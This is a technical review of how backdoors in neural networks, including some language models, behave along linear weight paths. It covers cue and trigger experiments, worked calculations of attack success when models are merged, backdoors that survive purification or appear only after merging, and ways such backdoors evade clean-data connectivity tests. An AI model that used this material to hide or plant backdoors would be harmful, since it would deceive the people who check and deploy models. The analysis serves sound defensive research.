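One experiment used networks trained separately from random weights instead of fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained model. Some were trained on images with the cue and others on images without it. Straight lines between the two kinds of network had barriers, even after their neurons were reordered to match. Quadratic curves could join them with low loss on the data used to fit the curve, but not on all the altered test sets.

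Lubana and colleagues cite earlier theory that a continuous path of zero loss can join any two zero-loss solutions, given certain activation functions and at least one more neuron per layer than the task needs. This holds regardless of which features the networks use, so a curved path with low ordinary loss is very weak evidence that two models work the same way.

### Fine-tuning that keeps or breaks the connection

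A second experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images with cues, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on images without them. They varied the initial learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the share of the original training images with the cue. After reordering neurons, they tested the straight line from the original network to its fine-tuned version.

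| Fine-tuning | Cue on some original training images | Cue on all original training images |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium learning rate | No barrier on images with the cue, and both networks respond similarly to altered images | Barrier, and the networks respond differently |
| Large learning rate | Barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignores the cue | Barrier, and the networks respond differently |

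With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network could do well on images without the cue while still using the cue when it was present. The cue never appeared in the new training data, so training did not penalise this. A large learning rate removed the dependence on the cue, but it can also destroy useful features from the earlier training, so the network needs nearly as much data as one trained from scratch.

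When every original image had the cue, even a small learning rate produced a barrier. The original network had learned to ignore the objects completely, so fine-tuning had to teach it a new way of classifying images without the cue.

### Creating a barrier on purpose

Lubana and colleagues used these results to design connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which tries to remove a model's dependence on a known cue. It deliberately creates a barrier between the new model and the original one. Let θ_C be the original weights and θ the weights being trained. A mixture with a share t of the original is θ(t) = (1 − t)θ + tθ_C. The training objective adds three terms:

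L(θ; images without the cue) + E_t |1 − L(θ(t); images with the cue)| + (1/K) Σ_k ‖r_k − s_k‖².

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second pushes the loss on the straight line towards 1. The value of t is drawn at random, most often near the middle. In the third, K is the number of classes, and r_k and s_k are the average values in the network's last hidden layer for class k, with and without the cue. Making these averages similar encourages the network to ignore the cue.

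The table gives accuracy (%) after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for networks originally trained with the cue on 70% of images. Ideally, the first three scores would be equal and the last would be at chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Cue kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
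| CIFAR-10, CBFT | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, CBFT without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, CBFT | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100, CBFT without the barrier term | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning with a medium learning rate of 0.01 gave good accuracy without the cue but left the network strongly dependent on it. On CIFAR-10, CBFT nearly removed this dependence. It helped much less on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was still 28 percentage points higher with the cue than without it.

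On both datasets, the barrier term mattered more than the term that matches the averages. Without the barrier term, the network still depended partly on the cue for CIFAR-10 and almost completely for CIFAR-100. Removing the matching term barely changed the CIFAR-10 scores, which were 72.9%, 65.2%, 71.3% and 8.3%. On Dominoes, however, removing it gave a network with 74.6% accuracy without the cue and only 28.2% with it. The network had apparently learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, which satisfies the barrier requirement but is still a dependence on the cue.

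CBFT also needs correctly labelled images that contain the cue. Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger could make such images, but someone checking a downloaded model usually doesn't know it.

### Two directions of inference

Lubana and colleagues conjecture from their experiments that two trained models are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after reordering neurons. Equivalently, mechanistically similar models can always be linearly connected, though this may require reordering neurons. The conjecture does not imply that connected models are mechanistically similar.

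Suppose a user has a trusted clean model and a suspect one, and finds no barrier between them on clean data. To conclude that the suspect model has no backdoor, the user must assume the converse, that connected models use the same mechanisms.

A model with two inputs shows how this can fail. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ both equal the correct answer y in every test example. Model A has weights (1, 0), so it uses only x₁. Model B has weights (0, 1), so it uses only x₂. A mixture with a share α of model B outputs

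(1 − α)x₁ + αx₂ = (1 − α)y + αy = y.

Every mixture makes no errors on this data, so there is no barrier. But changing x₂ alone makes B wrong, while A stays correct. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception for linear models and state that their claims do not rule out connections between dissimilar models.

Lubana and colleagues prove a restricted form of the converse for a small network. The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons all feed into the output with the same fixed positive weight, and the trained models fit every example exactly. If every model on the straight line between two of these models also fits the data exactly, the output for each example must stay constant along the line. A neuron that switched on or off partway would bend the output upwards, and no other neuron could bend it back down. Each neuron must therefore be active on the same examples in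 both models. They argue that the neurons cannot match in this way when one model uses a simple feature and the other a more complex one, so those models cannot be linearly connected.

They present this theorem as support for their conjecture, which requires similar models to be connected. But the theorem shows only that some dissimilar models are disconnected, so the main support for the conjecture is experimental.

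The theorem doesn't justify the reassuring inference about backdoors either. It assumes the path is tested on data that always contains both features, so models that use different features also have different active neurons on that data. If a backdoor trigger is absent from the test data, a model's use of it need not change which neurons are active there. Lubana and colleagues expect exceptions to be rare in practice, because training should find all the equally simple features that predict the label, but that argument doesn't cover a trigger that only one of the two models saw in training.

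The MNLI results also show that connected models can behave quite differently, even though being in the same basin made similar behaviour more likely. Within the larger group, accuracy on the word-overlap test averaged 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, infer a shared ability from linear connectivity. Using three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, they trained pairs of low-rank adapters from the same base model, one on English data and the other on data in another language. Performance was mostly flat along the straight lines between paired adapters, both for judging whether one sentence follows from another and for answering questions about a text. They conclude that the English adapter's ability on these tasks carries over to the other language.

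This conclusion is reasonable, but the endpoint scores are enough to support it without connectivity. The study tested every mixture in the other language and required the English adapter to perform as well there as the adapter trained on that language, which already shows that the ability carries over. A comparable test for a backdoor would measure the path on triggered inputs, so nothing would need to be inferred from connectivity on clean data.

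Their stricter requirement also affects their finding that mathematics adapters are disconnected. That finding rests on the four pairs left after they excluded cases where training on the other language did not improve on the base model. In two pairs, accuracy dipped along the line. In the other two, it rose steadily towards the adapter trained on the other language, which does not by itself indicate a barrier.

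A barrier is not good evidence of a backdoor either. The BERT models on MNLI had barriers between them although nobody had tampered with the training data. At most, the conjecture would let a user conclude from a barrier that two models differ in some mechanism, and that difference might be a harmless one in how they process sentences.

### How a trigger differs from a cue

Cues and triggers are both patterns that a model can use instead of an input's normal content. A model can learn either one because the pattern predicts the training label, and later training on data without the pattern creates little pressure to unlearn it. Lubana and colleagues' experiments are therefore relevant to backdoors, but two differences limit how far their results apply to them.

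A cue is common in the data that they used to test for barriers, while a trigger is rare or absent in ordinary test data. Suppose a share p of the test inputs contain the pattern. The total loss is

L = (1 − p)L_without + pL_with,

where L_without and L_with are the average losses on inputs without and with the pattern. If mixing two models raises L_with by 5 and leaves L_without unchanged, the total rises by 3 when p is 0.6, but by only 0.005 when p is 0.001. When p is zero, as in an ordinary clean test set, the total does not change at all.

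Cues and triggers also differ in what the model does when the pattern is missing. Because a cue points to the correct label, a model can use it instead of the object and then fail when the cue disappears. A trigger points to the attacker's label, and a successful backdoored model must still classify ordinary inputs correctly. The backdoored digit classifiers described earlier made almost no more errors on clean images than honestly trained ones. A backdoored model and a clean one can therefore share most of the features that determine clean loss. This makes a low-loss straight line between them more plausible than one between a network that uses only a cue and a network that uses only objects.

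For the same reason, the networks trained with a cue on every image are a poor comparison for a backdoored model. They had to learn to classify images without the cue during fine-tuning, while a backdoored model can already classify images without its trigger. A closer comparison is a network trained with the cue on only some images, then fine-tuned at a small or medium learning rate. In that case, the straight line had no barriers and the network kept using the cue. This suggests that mild fine-tuning on clean data may also leave a backdoor in place, although Lubana and colleagues did not test triggers. Min and colleagues' ASR curves give more direct evidence.

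## What can happen to a triggered input between the endpoints

When a mixture of two models receives a triggered image, it scores each class, and the attack succeeds if the attacker's class scores highest. If these scores were the same mixture of the two endpoints' scores, we could calculate the ASR curve from the endpoints' scores. Experiments on ordinary data suggest that this is often nearly true for models fine-tuned from the same starting point. If it also holds on triggered inputs, a strong backdoor will usually survive averaging with one clean model, and a backdoor that works well in both endpoints can't disappear between them. The more sharply the scores curve along a real path, the further they can depart from this mixture.

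### Features that mix like weights

A layer's features are the values it passes to the next layer. Let f⁽ˡ⁾(θ) be the features of layer l for some input. In the last layer, these are the class scores. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* defines layerwise linear feature connectivity as the property that, for every layer and every α, some positive number c satisfies

c · f⁽ˡ⁾(θ(α)) = (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ_A) + αf⁽ˡ⁾(θ_B).

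The mixed network's features then point in the same direction as the mixture of the endpoints' features, but they can be longer or shorter.

The researchers tested this on straight paths between image classifiers that were already linearly connected. Some pairs had shared the early part of their training, and others had trained separately before the researchers reordered one network's neurons. No pair came from fine-tuning a pre-trained model. On each test image, they measured the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It was close to 1 in nearly every layer, for networks ranging from a small one on MNIST to ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet. The endpoints' own features were clearly less similar to each other, so similarity between the endpoints does not by itself explain the match. The match was much worse for separately trained networks with no linear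 connection.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a stronger version in models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. Cross-task linearity drops the scaling factor:

f⁽ˡ⁾(θ(α)) ≈ (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ_A) + αf⁽ˡ⁾(θ_B).

"Cross-task" means the two models can be fine-tuned on different datasets. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues pre-trained a small network on upright digits and fine-tuned four copies on digits rotated by different angles. In another, they pre-trained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-100 classes and fine-tuned copies on four other sets of five classes. For every pair of copies, they compared the direction and length of the features on the straight path with the linear prediction, and both were close to it.

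Zhou and colleagues also tested larger models, including CLIP image models fine-tuned on eight datasets and T5 language models fine-tuned on six. For these models, they examined midpoints between versions that kept only part of the change from fine-tuning, which shortens the path and makes linearity easier to achieve. They left a thorough study of large language models to future work.

All of these tests used ordinary test data from both of a pair's fine-tuning datasets, so every input was of a kind that only one of the two models had seen during fine-tuning. Triggered images are similar, since only the backdoored model has trained on them. Linearity could therefore extend to them, although a rotated digit doesn't require the abrupt change of answer that a trigger does.

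### Why the features mix this way

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* identifies two conditions that together imply layerwise linear feature connectivity in networks with the activation max(0, x). One of them, commutativity, concerns the weights. Suppose a layer has weight matrices W_A and W_B in the two models, and receives features h_A and h_B. If the incoming features mix linearly, the mixed layer computes

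[(1 − α)W_A + αW_B] · [(1 − α)h_A + αh_B].

Multiplying this out and subtracting the linear mixture of W_A h_A and W_B h_B leaves

−α(1 − α)(W_B − W_A)(h_B − h_A).

Commutativity means that multiplying the change in a layer's weights by the change in the features it receives gives zero.

The other condition, weak additivity, requires that applying max(0, x) to a mixture of two values give nearly the same result as applying it to each value and then mixing. The results are identical when both values have the same sign, but the condition fails when a neuron is on in one model and off in the other.

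Both conditions depend on the input as well as the weights, so they can hold on clean images and fail on triggered ones.

Pre-training seems to help features mix linearly. Zhou and colleagues varied the pre-training of a ResNet-18 from 0 to 20 epochs and found that the features came closer to linear mixing as pre-training increased. The length of fine-tuning mattered less. Linearity also improved when the fine-tuning data were more like the pre-training data, but making the two fine-tuning datasets more similar to each other had little effect. This last result suggests that a difference between poisoned and clean training sets need not prevent linear mixing.

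None of this means that networks are linear functions of their weights. In earlier work that Zhou and colleagues discuss, first-order approximations around the pre-trained weights performed worse than the fine-tuned models they replaced. Zhou and colleagues claim only approximate linearity between fine-tuned models, so the size of the error matters.

### One triggered image

Suppose that someone adds a trigger to a picture of a dog, and the attacker wants the model to answer "ship". Define the lead as the score for "ship" minus the score for "dog". In this invented example, the lead is −4 in the clean model and +10 in the backdoored one. If the scores mix exactly linearly, the lead at backdoor share α is

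m(α) = (1 − α)(−4) + α(10) = −4 + 14α.

The lead crosses zero at α = 4/14, or about 0.29. At α = 1/2, the average of the two models, the lead is +3, so the backdoor still works on this image. At α = 1/6, the lead is about −1.7, and the model correctly classifies the image as "dog".

Averaging one backdoored model with five clean ones gives the backdoored model a share of one sixth. The other endpoint of the path is then the average of the five clean models. If the backdoored model has a lead of +10 and each clean model has a lead of −4, the average lead is (10 − 5 × 4)/6, again about −1.7. The backdoored model would need a lead above +20 to make the average positive.

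The weaker property with the scaling factor c gives the same predictions, because multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change which is highest. With more than two classes, the attacker's class must score higher than every other class, and each of these score differences is also linear in α. So if the attack succeeds on an image at some point on the path and at the backdoored endpoint, it succeeds everywhere in between.

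In general, if the lead is −a in the clean model and +b in the backdoored one, the answer flips at

α = a / (a + b).

With a = 4, a lead of +40 in the backdoored model moves the flip to α = 0.09, and a lead of +1 moves it to α = 0.8. In both cases, the attack succeeds on the image at α = 1. Endpoint ASR depends only on whether the lead is positive for each image, so two backdoors with the same endpoint ASR can have very different curves.

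### How far the lead can bend

Zhou and colleagues prove that the deviation from linear mixing depends on the curvature and on the squared distance between the two models. Their bound uses the curvature at a single point and adds an error term of unspecified size that grows with the cube of the distance, so it isn't enough to determine whether a particular lead changes sign. *From Parameters to Feature Space*, which proposes a defence against backdoors in merged models, derives a more useful bound by limiting the curvature along the whole path.

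Let d be the distance between the two models' weights, and let λ be an upper limit on the size of the lead's curvature in any direction, at any point on the straight path. The lead then differs from its linear prediction by at most

α(1 − α)λd² / 2.

This is the earlier curvature argument for the loss barrier, applied to a lead instead of a loss and in both directions. The derivation starts from an exact formula for the deviation:

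m(α) − [(1 − α)m(0) + αm(1)] = −∫₀¹ k(t) m″(t) dt.

Here m″(t) is the second derivative of the lead along the path, and k(t) is the weight given to the bending at each point. The weight rises linearly from zero at t = 0 to α(1 − α) at t = α, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1, so bending matters most near the chosen mixture and least near the endpoints. Since |m″(t)| is at most λd², the deviation is at most λd² times the area under k. The region under k is a triangle with base 1 and height α(1 − α), so its area is α(1 − α)/2.

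At the midpoint the area is 0.125. A remark in *From Parameters to Feature Space* gives 0.25, but that is the triangle's height, and the formula in the paper's proof gives 0.125.

The table applies the bound to the dog picture, with λd² = 16.

| α | α(1 − α)/2 | Lead under exact linearity | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1/6 | 0.069 | −1.7 | −2.8 to −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.094 | −0.5 | −2 to 1 |
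| 0.5 | 0.125 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.094 | 6.5 | 5 to 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Even with the worst possible deviation, the backdoor is still on at α = 1/2 and off at α = 1/6, as concluded earlier. The bound determines whether the backdoor is on for every α except those between about 0.20 and 0.43.

The worst case requires the lead to bend by the maximum amount, in the same direction, along the whole path, which can happen. In the earlier example of two networks with hidden units in opposite orders, the mixture's output for x = 1 is (1 − 2α)², which has a second derivative of 8 everywhere. The bound at the midpoint is therefore 8 × 0.125 = 1, which is exactly the output lost by averaging.

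Zhou and colleagues tested how well curvature and distance predict the deviation, using ResNet-20 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from one checkpoint. The product of curvature and squared distance explained about 90% of the variation in the midpoint deviation, compared with 78% for curvature alone and 84% for squared distance alone. However, they measured deviation in the loss on ordinary data rather than in class scores, and they measured curvature only at the shared checkpoint. The result supports the general form of the bound but doesn't show how large λd² is for a backdoor.

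### From one image to an ASR curve

Each triggered image has its own lead in each of the two models, so each image has its own flip point. Under exact linearity, the ASR at α is the share of images whose lead is positive at that α. If every image had leads of −4 and +10, the ASR would jump from 0% to 100% at α = 0.29. When the leads vary across images, the ASR follows a smooth curve instead.

Suppose the leads in the clean and backdoored models are independent and normally distributed, with mean −4 and standard deviation 2 in the clean model and mean 10 and standard deviation 4 in the backdoored model. At share α, the leads are then normally distributed with mean −4 + 14α and standard deviation √[4(1 − α)² + 16α²]. The ASR is the fraction of leads above zero.

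| α | 0 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, identical images | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, spread of leads | 2% | 18% | 39% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

When the backdoored model has a one-sixth share, the attack fails on the typical image but still works on about one image in six. A gradual attack success rate (ASR) curve is therefore not evidence that individual predictions change gradually, or that scores fail to mix linearly. The curve is also usually not straight. Here, the ASR halfway between the two models is 91%, compared with an endpoint average of about 51%.

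### Four kinds of endpoint pair

The same calculation covers every combination of clean and backdoored endpoints. The table uses a lead of +10 for a model that responds to the trigger and −4 for one that does not. The last column gives the value λd² must exceed before the bound allows the opposite result at the midpoint.

| Endpoints | Lead in A | Lead in B | Linear lead at midpoint | λd² needed to reverse it |
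|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B backdoored | −4 | +10 | +3 | above 24 |
| Both, same trigger and target | +10 | +10 | +10 | above 80 |
| Both, different triggers, with A's trigger present | +10 | −4 | +3 | above 24 |
| Neither | −4 | −4 | −4 | above 32 |

**Only one endpoint has a backdoor.** The dog picture is an example of this case. Under linear mixing, the ASR should rise as the backdoored model's share grows, except on the few images that the clean model already misclassifies as the target class. A curve that rises and then clearly falls would be evidence against linear mixing on triggered inputs.

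**Both endpoints have the same backdoor.** If both models score the attacker's class highest on a triggered input, so does every weighted average of their scores. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* uses this argument to show that, if layerwise linear feature connectivity holds exactly and neither endpoint has an error rate above ε, no model on the line between them has an error rate above 2ε. The proof works for any labels, including the attacker's. If both endpoints have an ASR of 99%, every model between them would therefore have an ASR of at least 98%, provided that linearity holds on triggered images.

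One of the invented ASR curves in the opening section fell from 99% at both ends to 4% in the middle, which cannot happen under linear mixing. With these leads, λd² would have to exceed 80 for the backdoor to fail on even a typical image at the midpoint. The drop that Zhao and colleagues measured doesn't contradict this, because their path was curved and their models did not come from a shared pre-trained start.

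**The endpoints have different backdoors.** If the triggers differ, each backdoor behaves as it would if the other endpoint were clean. B's backdoor works when α is above 0.29, and A's works when α is below 0.71. Both work between these values, so averaging two compromised models can produce a model that responds to either attacker's trigger.

Suppose the models have the same trigger but different target classes. Model A classifies a triggered image of a dog as "ship", and model B classifies it as "truck". Each model gives its own target a lead of +10 over "dog" and the other target a lead of −4. The leads are then 10 − 14α for "ship" and −4 + 14α for "truck". The answer changes from "ship" to "truck" at the midpoint, where both lead "dog" by 3, so the mixture never answers correctly. If the backdoors are weaker and the +10 leads are only +3, both targets trail "dog" for α between 0.43 and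 0.57, so the backdoors cancel out in that range and the mixture answers correctly.

**If neither endpoint has a backdoor**, exact linearity rules one out between them, because two negative leads can't average to a positive one. But attackers have designed backdoors that appear only after merging. If the merged model lies on the straight line between the endpoints, such an attack must rely on curvature. For these leads, λd² must be above 32 at the midpoint.

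This protection applies only to averages. Another common way to merge models is to add their task vectors, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained ones. Suppose the lead on a triggered image is −6 in the pre-trained model and −1 in each of two fine-tuned models. Under exact linearity, their average also has a lead of −1. But each task vector raises the lead by 5, so adding both in full to the pre-trained model gives −6 + 5 + 5 = +4. The backdoor appears without any curvature because the merged model is not on the line between the two fine-tuned models.

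### When linear mixing may fail

The bound assumes that the lead changes smoothly along the path, but the activation max(0, x) has a sharp corner. Suppose a backdoor uses one hidden unit, whose input on a triggered image is −14 in the clean model and +14 in the backdoored one. The unit's output adds to a lead that would otherwise be −4:

m(α) = −4 + max(0, 28α − 14).

The endpoint leads are −4 and +10, as before, but the unit stays off until the midpoint, where the lead is −4 instead of +3. The attack begins to work only at α = 0.64. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, so measuring curvature at a few other points would reveal no bending. Many language models use smooth activations, which satisfy the assumption, but a smooth version of this unit would still have very high curvature where it switches on.

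The target's lead can also curve smoothly along the path when a backdoor depends on changes in several layers. Suppose one layer detects the trigger and the next uses that signal to raise the target's score, and the clean model has neither part. In a mixture, each part has strength α, so their combined effect grows with α². If the lead is −4 + 14α², it is −0.5 at the midpoint, and the attack starts to work at α = 0.53. If four layers each had to contribute, the effect would grow with α⁴ and the attack would start to work at α = 0.73. Backdoors like these would have a low ASR over much of the path, as in another of the invented curves.

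In both examples, the part of the network that detects the trigger is off on clean images in every mixture, so the backdoor has no effect on clean scores, which can mix perfectly linearly. Tests of linearity on clean data would therefore miss the problem.

Even on triggered images, a cosine similarity close to 1 would not be precise enough to establish which score is higher at the midpoint. Suppose the linearly predicted scores for an image form a vector with norm 20, and its cosine similarity to the real scores is 0.99. After rescaling, the remaining error can have a norm of about 2.9 and change the difference between two scores by about 4, which is enough to reverse the midpoint lead of +3.

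*From Parameters to Feature Space* includes one test with a backdoored endpoint. It measures linearity on the straight path between a backdoored merged model and a second model trained to counteract the backdoor, both starting from the same pre-trained CLIP weights. Linearity held along the whole path at first, but after the second model was trained further, it held only when the backdoored model's share of the mix was between 0 and about 0.4. The paper does not state whether the test images carried a trigger.

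They also estimated the curvature along the direction between the two models. The squared distance grew from 0.33 to 6.85 during training, while the second derivative along the path stayed between 1.40 and 2.32. They take this as evidence that the deviation from linearity stayed small. But they measured the curvature of the loss, not of a lead, so these values can't be compared with the thresholds of 24, 32 and 80. They also measured it only at the second model's end of the path, using images with a learned alteration in place of the real trigger. Linear mixing still broke down closer to the backdoored end, and a measurement at the other end could easily miss that.

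## The path between a backdoored model and a clean or purified one

When one endpoint has a working backdoor and the other does not, the attack success rate (ASR) along the linear path between them should rise with the backdoored model's share of the weights. Min and colleagues measured this rise between backdoored image classifiers and purified versions of them. The attack returned mainly in the half of the path nearer the backdoored model, while clean accuracy barely changed. Most of the purified models relearned the attack very quickly, so a low ASR at one endpoint is not good evidence that the backdoor is gone. A smaller experiment on a Qwen language model suggests that its backdoor was even easier to switch off by mixing, but that result is harder to interpret.

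### ASR curves for purified image classifiers

Min and colleagues planted backdoors with four attacks. BadNets places a small checkerboard patch in the lower right corner of an image, and Blended mixes faint random noise into the whole image. SSBA adds a nearly invisible pattern that differs between images. The label-consistent attack (LC) alters only training images that already belong to the target class, so none of the labels are wrong. In most experiments, 5% or 10% of the training images were poisoned.

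The starting weights depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | Networks | Starting weights | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 | Random | All four |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Pre-trained on ImageNet | BadNets, Blended, SSBA |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | Pre-trained on ImageNet | BadNets, Blended, SSBA |

Min and colleagues then purified the backdoored models with five existing methods, using only a small set of clean images. ANP prunes neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the network in different ways. BTI-DBF first reconstructs a likely trigger, then trains the network to give the correct answer when that trigger is present. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels. They call this exact purification, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it.

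Every purified model is made from the backdoored model at the other end of its path, whereas people who merge models usually combine two that were fine-tuned separately.

On CIFAR-10, most purified models regained an ASR above 20% in the half of the path where the backdoored model's share, α, exceeds 0.5. After exact purification, the ASR stayed at about 2% or less until α exceeded about 0.8. These curves resemble the invented example in which the attack stays weak until near the backdoored end.

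These figures are averages over the attacks, so an ASR of 20% could mean that each of four attacks succeeds 20% of the time, or that one succeeds 80% of the time and the others always fail. The figures are for networks trained from random weights. Min and colleagues also plotted curves for the networks that started from ImageNet weights, but they give no comparable numbers in the text.

The late rise in ASR after exact purification has two plausible explanations. One is that scores mix linearly and the purified model strongly rejects the attacker's class on triggered images, which training directly on those images could cause. Under linear mixing, an attack that starts to work on an image at α = 0.8 requires the purified model to reject the attacker's class by four times the margin by which the backdoored model favors it. The other explanation is that scores on triggered images do not mix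 linearly, perhaps because the backdoor needs several layers to work together. The ASR alone can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the class scores along the path would help.

The curves are only indirect evidence about a clean model fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights. Such a model has not been trained either to respond to the trigger or to ignore it. Its lead on triggered images could therefore be quite different from a purified model's, as could the point on the path where the attack begins to work.

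The attacker's learning rate schedule can also determine whether common purification methods produce a low-ASR endpoint. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained BadNets models on CIFAR-10 with two schedules. Three common purification methods lowered the ASR to 5% or less in all 33 trials when the learning rate had decayed during the original training, but in only 15 of 33 when it had stayed constant.

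### Are the two models in different basins?

Min and colleagues conclude from their curves that backdoored and purified models lie in different loss basins. They plot 1 − ASR, the error rate on triggered images when the attacker's class counts as correct, and describe its rise along the path as a barrier. But purification is meant to raise this error, from near 0% in the backdoored model to near 100% in the purified one, so the curve must rise somewhere between them.

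A barrier is informative about basins when both endpoints do well on the dataset and the models between them do worse. Here, only one endpoint does well, and the labels determine which. The table illustrates this with invented, rounded percentages for a model like the exactly purified ones. In this example, every answer a model gives is either the correct one or the attacker's.

| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 |
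|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| Error with the attacker's labels | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 1 |
| Excess over the straight line | 0 | 24 | 49 | 73 | 0 |
| Error with the true labels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| Excess over the straight line | 0 | −24 | −49 | −73 | 0 |

With the attacker's labels, the error is up to 73 percentage points above the straight line between the endpoint errors, but with the true labels it is never above that line. The same path therefore has either a large barrier or none, depending on the labels. Neither error curve peaks between the endpoints, since each only rises or only falls along the path.

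The formula Frankle and colleagues use, which subtracts the mean endpoint error from the highest error on the path, is no better here. It gives 48.5 points with either set of labels. It would give the same result if the ASR rose linearly, so it only measures how much the endpoints differ.

Min and colleagues reported a better test of the basin claim in an appendix, where they measured error on clean images along these paths for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. They found almost no barrier for any of the purification methods, so the backdoored and purified models are in the same basin on clean data. This is expected when one model comes from mild tuning of the other.

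Networks all along the path classify ordinary images about equally well, but the attack success rate (ASR) goes from a few percent at one end to about 99% at the other. A low barrier on clean data is therefore compatible with a backdoor that is active over only part of the path. However, the clean-data measurements come from networks trained from random weights, so the same test on the networks that started from ImageNet weights would be valuable.

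Min and colleagues also measured the ASR along straight paths between the exactly purified model and models purified by the other methods, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It stayed low along all of them, which they interpret as evidence that the purified models share a basin. Mixing these models did not bring the attack back, although a mixture could still misclassify triggered images as a class other than the attacker's target.

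### Why a low ASR can hide a backdoor

ASR depends only on which class scores highest. If the attacker's class trails only narrowly in a purified model, then by the earlier formula for the flip point, mixing in a small share of the backdoored model restores the attack. Fine-tuning on clean images also provides little training signal for unlearning a trigger, as with the cues that Lubana and colleagues planted.

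To test whether purified models still had traces of the backdoor, Min and colleagues briefly retrained them on a small dataset of mostly clean images, with a few triggered ones that had the attacker's label. They retrained models that had never had a backdoor in the same way. If purification had removed everything a model learned about the trigger, the purified model should relearn the attack about as slowly as a clean model learns it.

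The table gives the average ASR, in percent, before and after this retraining. The original backdoored models were trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The ANP and I-BAU results cover only CIFAR-10.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 | below 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 | below 0.1 | 0.5 |
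| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 | – | – |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 | – | – |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 | 2.2 | 90.5 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 | 0.7 | 84.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 | 2.7 | 58.6 |

The ASR before retraining was a poor predictor of the ASR after it. On CIFAR-10, retraining raised the ASR of FST models from 0.7%, the same as that of models that had never had a backdoor, to 93.9%. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results are especially relevant to fine-tuning because those networks started from ImageNet weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, models purified by FT-SAM, FST or BTI-DBF reached an ASR between 38% and 99% after retraining, depending on the method and attack, while clean models stayed below 3%.

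The attack did not return as strongly in every purified model. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, I-BAU models reached only 18% ASR for BadNets, and FT-SAM models reached 18% for LC. With 1% poisoning, ResNet-18 models that ANP had purified against Blended reached 0.8%, below the 2.8% for clean models. Some ordinary methods may therefore remove a backdoor quite thoroughly in some cases, but we can't tell which cases from the ASR before retraining.

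The retraining test is sensitive to the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues used very few because a larger number could teach the attack to a clean model too. The test therefore measures how fast a model learns the attack, and clean models are essential for interpreting it. Those clean models had not been purified, however, and purification might make any network quicker to learn new patterns. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models that went through exact purification were also fine-tuned and still resisted the retraining.

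Min and colleagues could also revive the attack without changing any weights, by adding small learned perturbations to triggered images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR of purified models by an average of 66 percentage points. Perturbations designed for one purification method also had some effect on models purified by other methods, with an average ASR of 32%.

The disturbances had little effect on clean models, but this is weaker evidence than the retraining results. An earlier version of the attack fooled clean models. Min and colleagues then trained the disturbances not to work on an exactly purified model, which they used in place of a clean one. The low ASR on clean models is therefore at least partly due to the attack's design.

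### Does the ASR curve explain the recovery?

Min and colleagues think that purified models relearn the attack because most purification methods leave them too close to the backdoored model along the path, so a few training steps are enough to return them to the region where the attack works. Exact purification moves the model further away, so the same retraining doesn't reach that region.

The evidence fits this explanation. Exact purification kept the ASR low over the longest stretch of the path, and the models it produced resisted retraining. So did the models produced by path-aware minimization, which Min and colleagues designed to keep the ASR low over more of the path.

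However, exact purification is also the only method that teaches the network the correct answer for images with the real trigger. This could both make the attack harder to relearn and delay its return along the path, without either effect causing the other. BTI-DBF does the same with a reconstructed trigger, but its models relearned the attack easily. Min and colleagues take this to mean that the reconstruction misses some of what the network learned about the real trigger.

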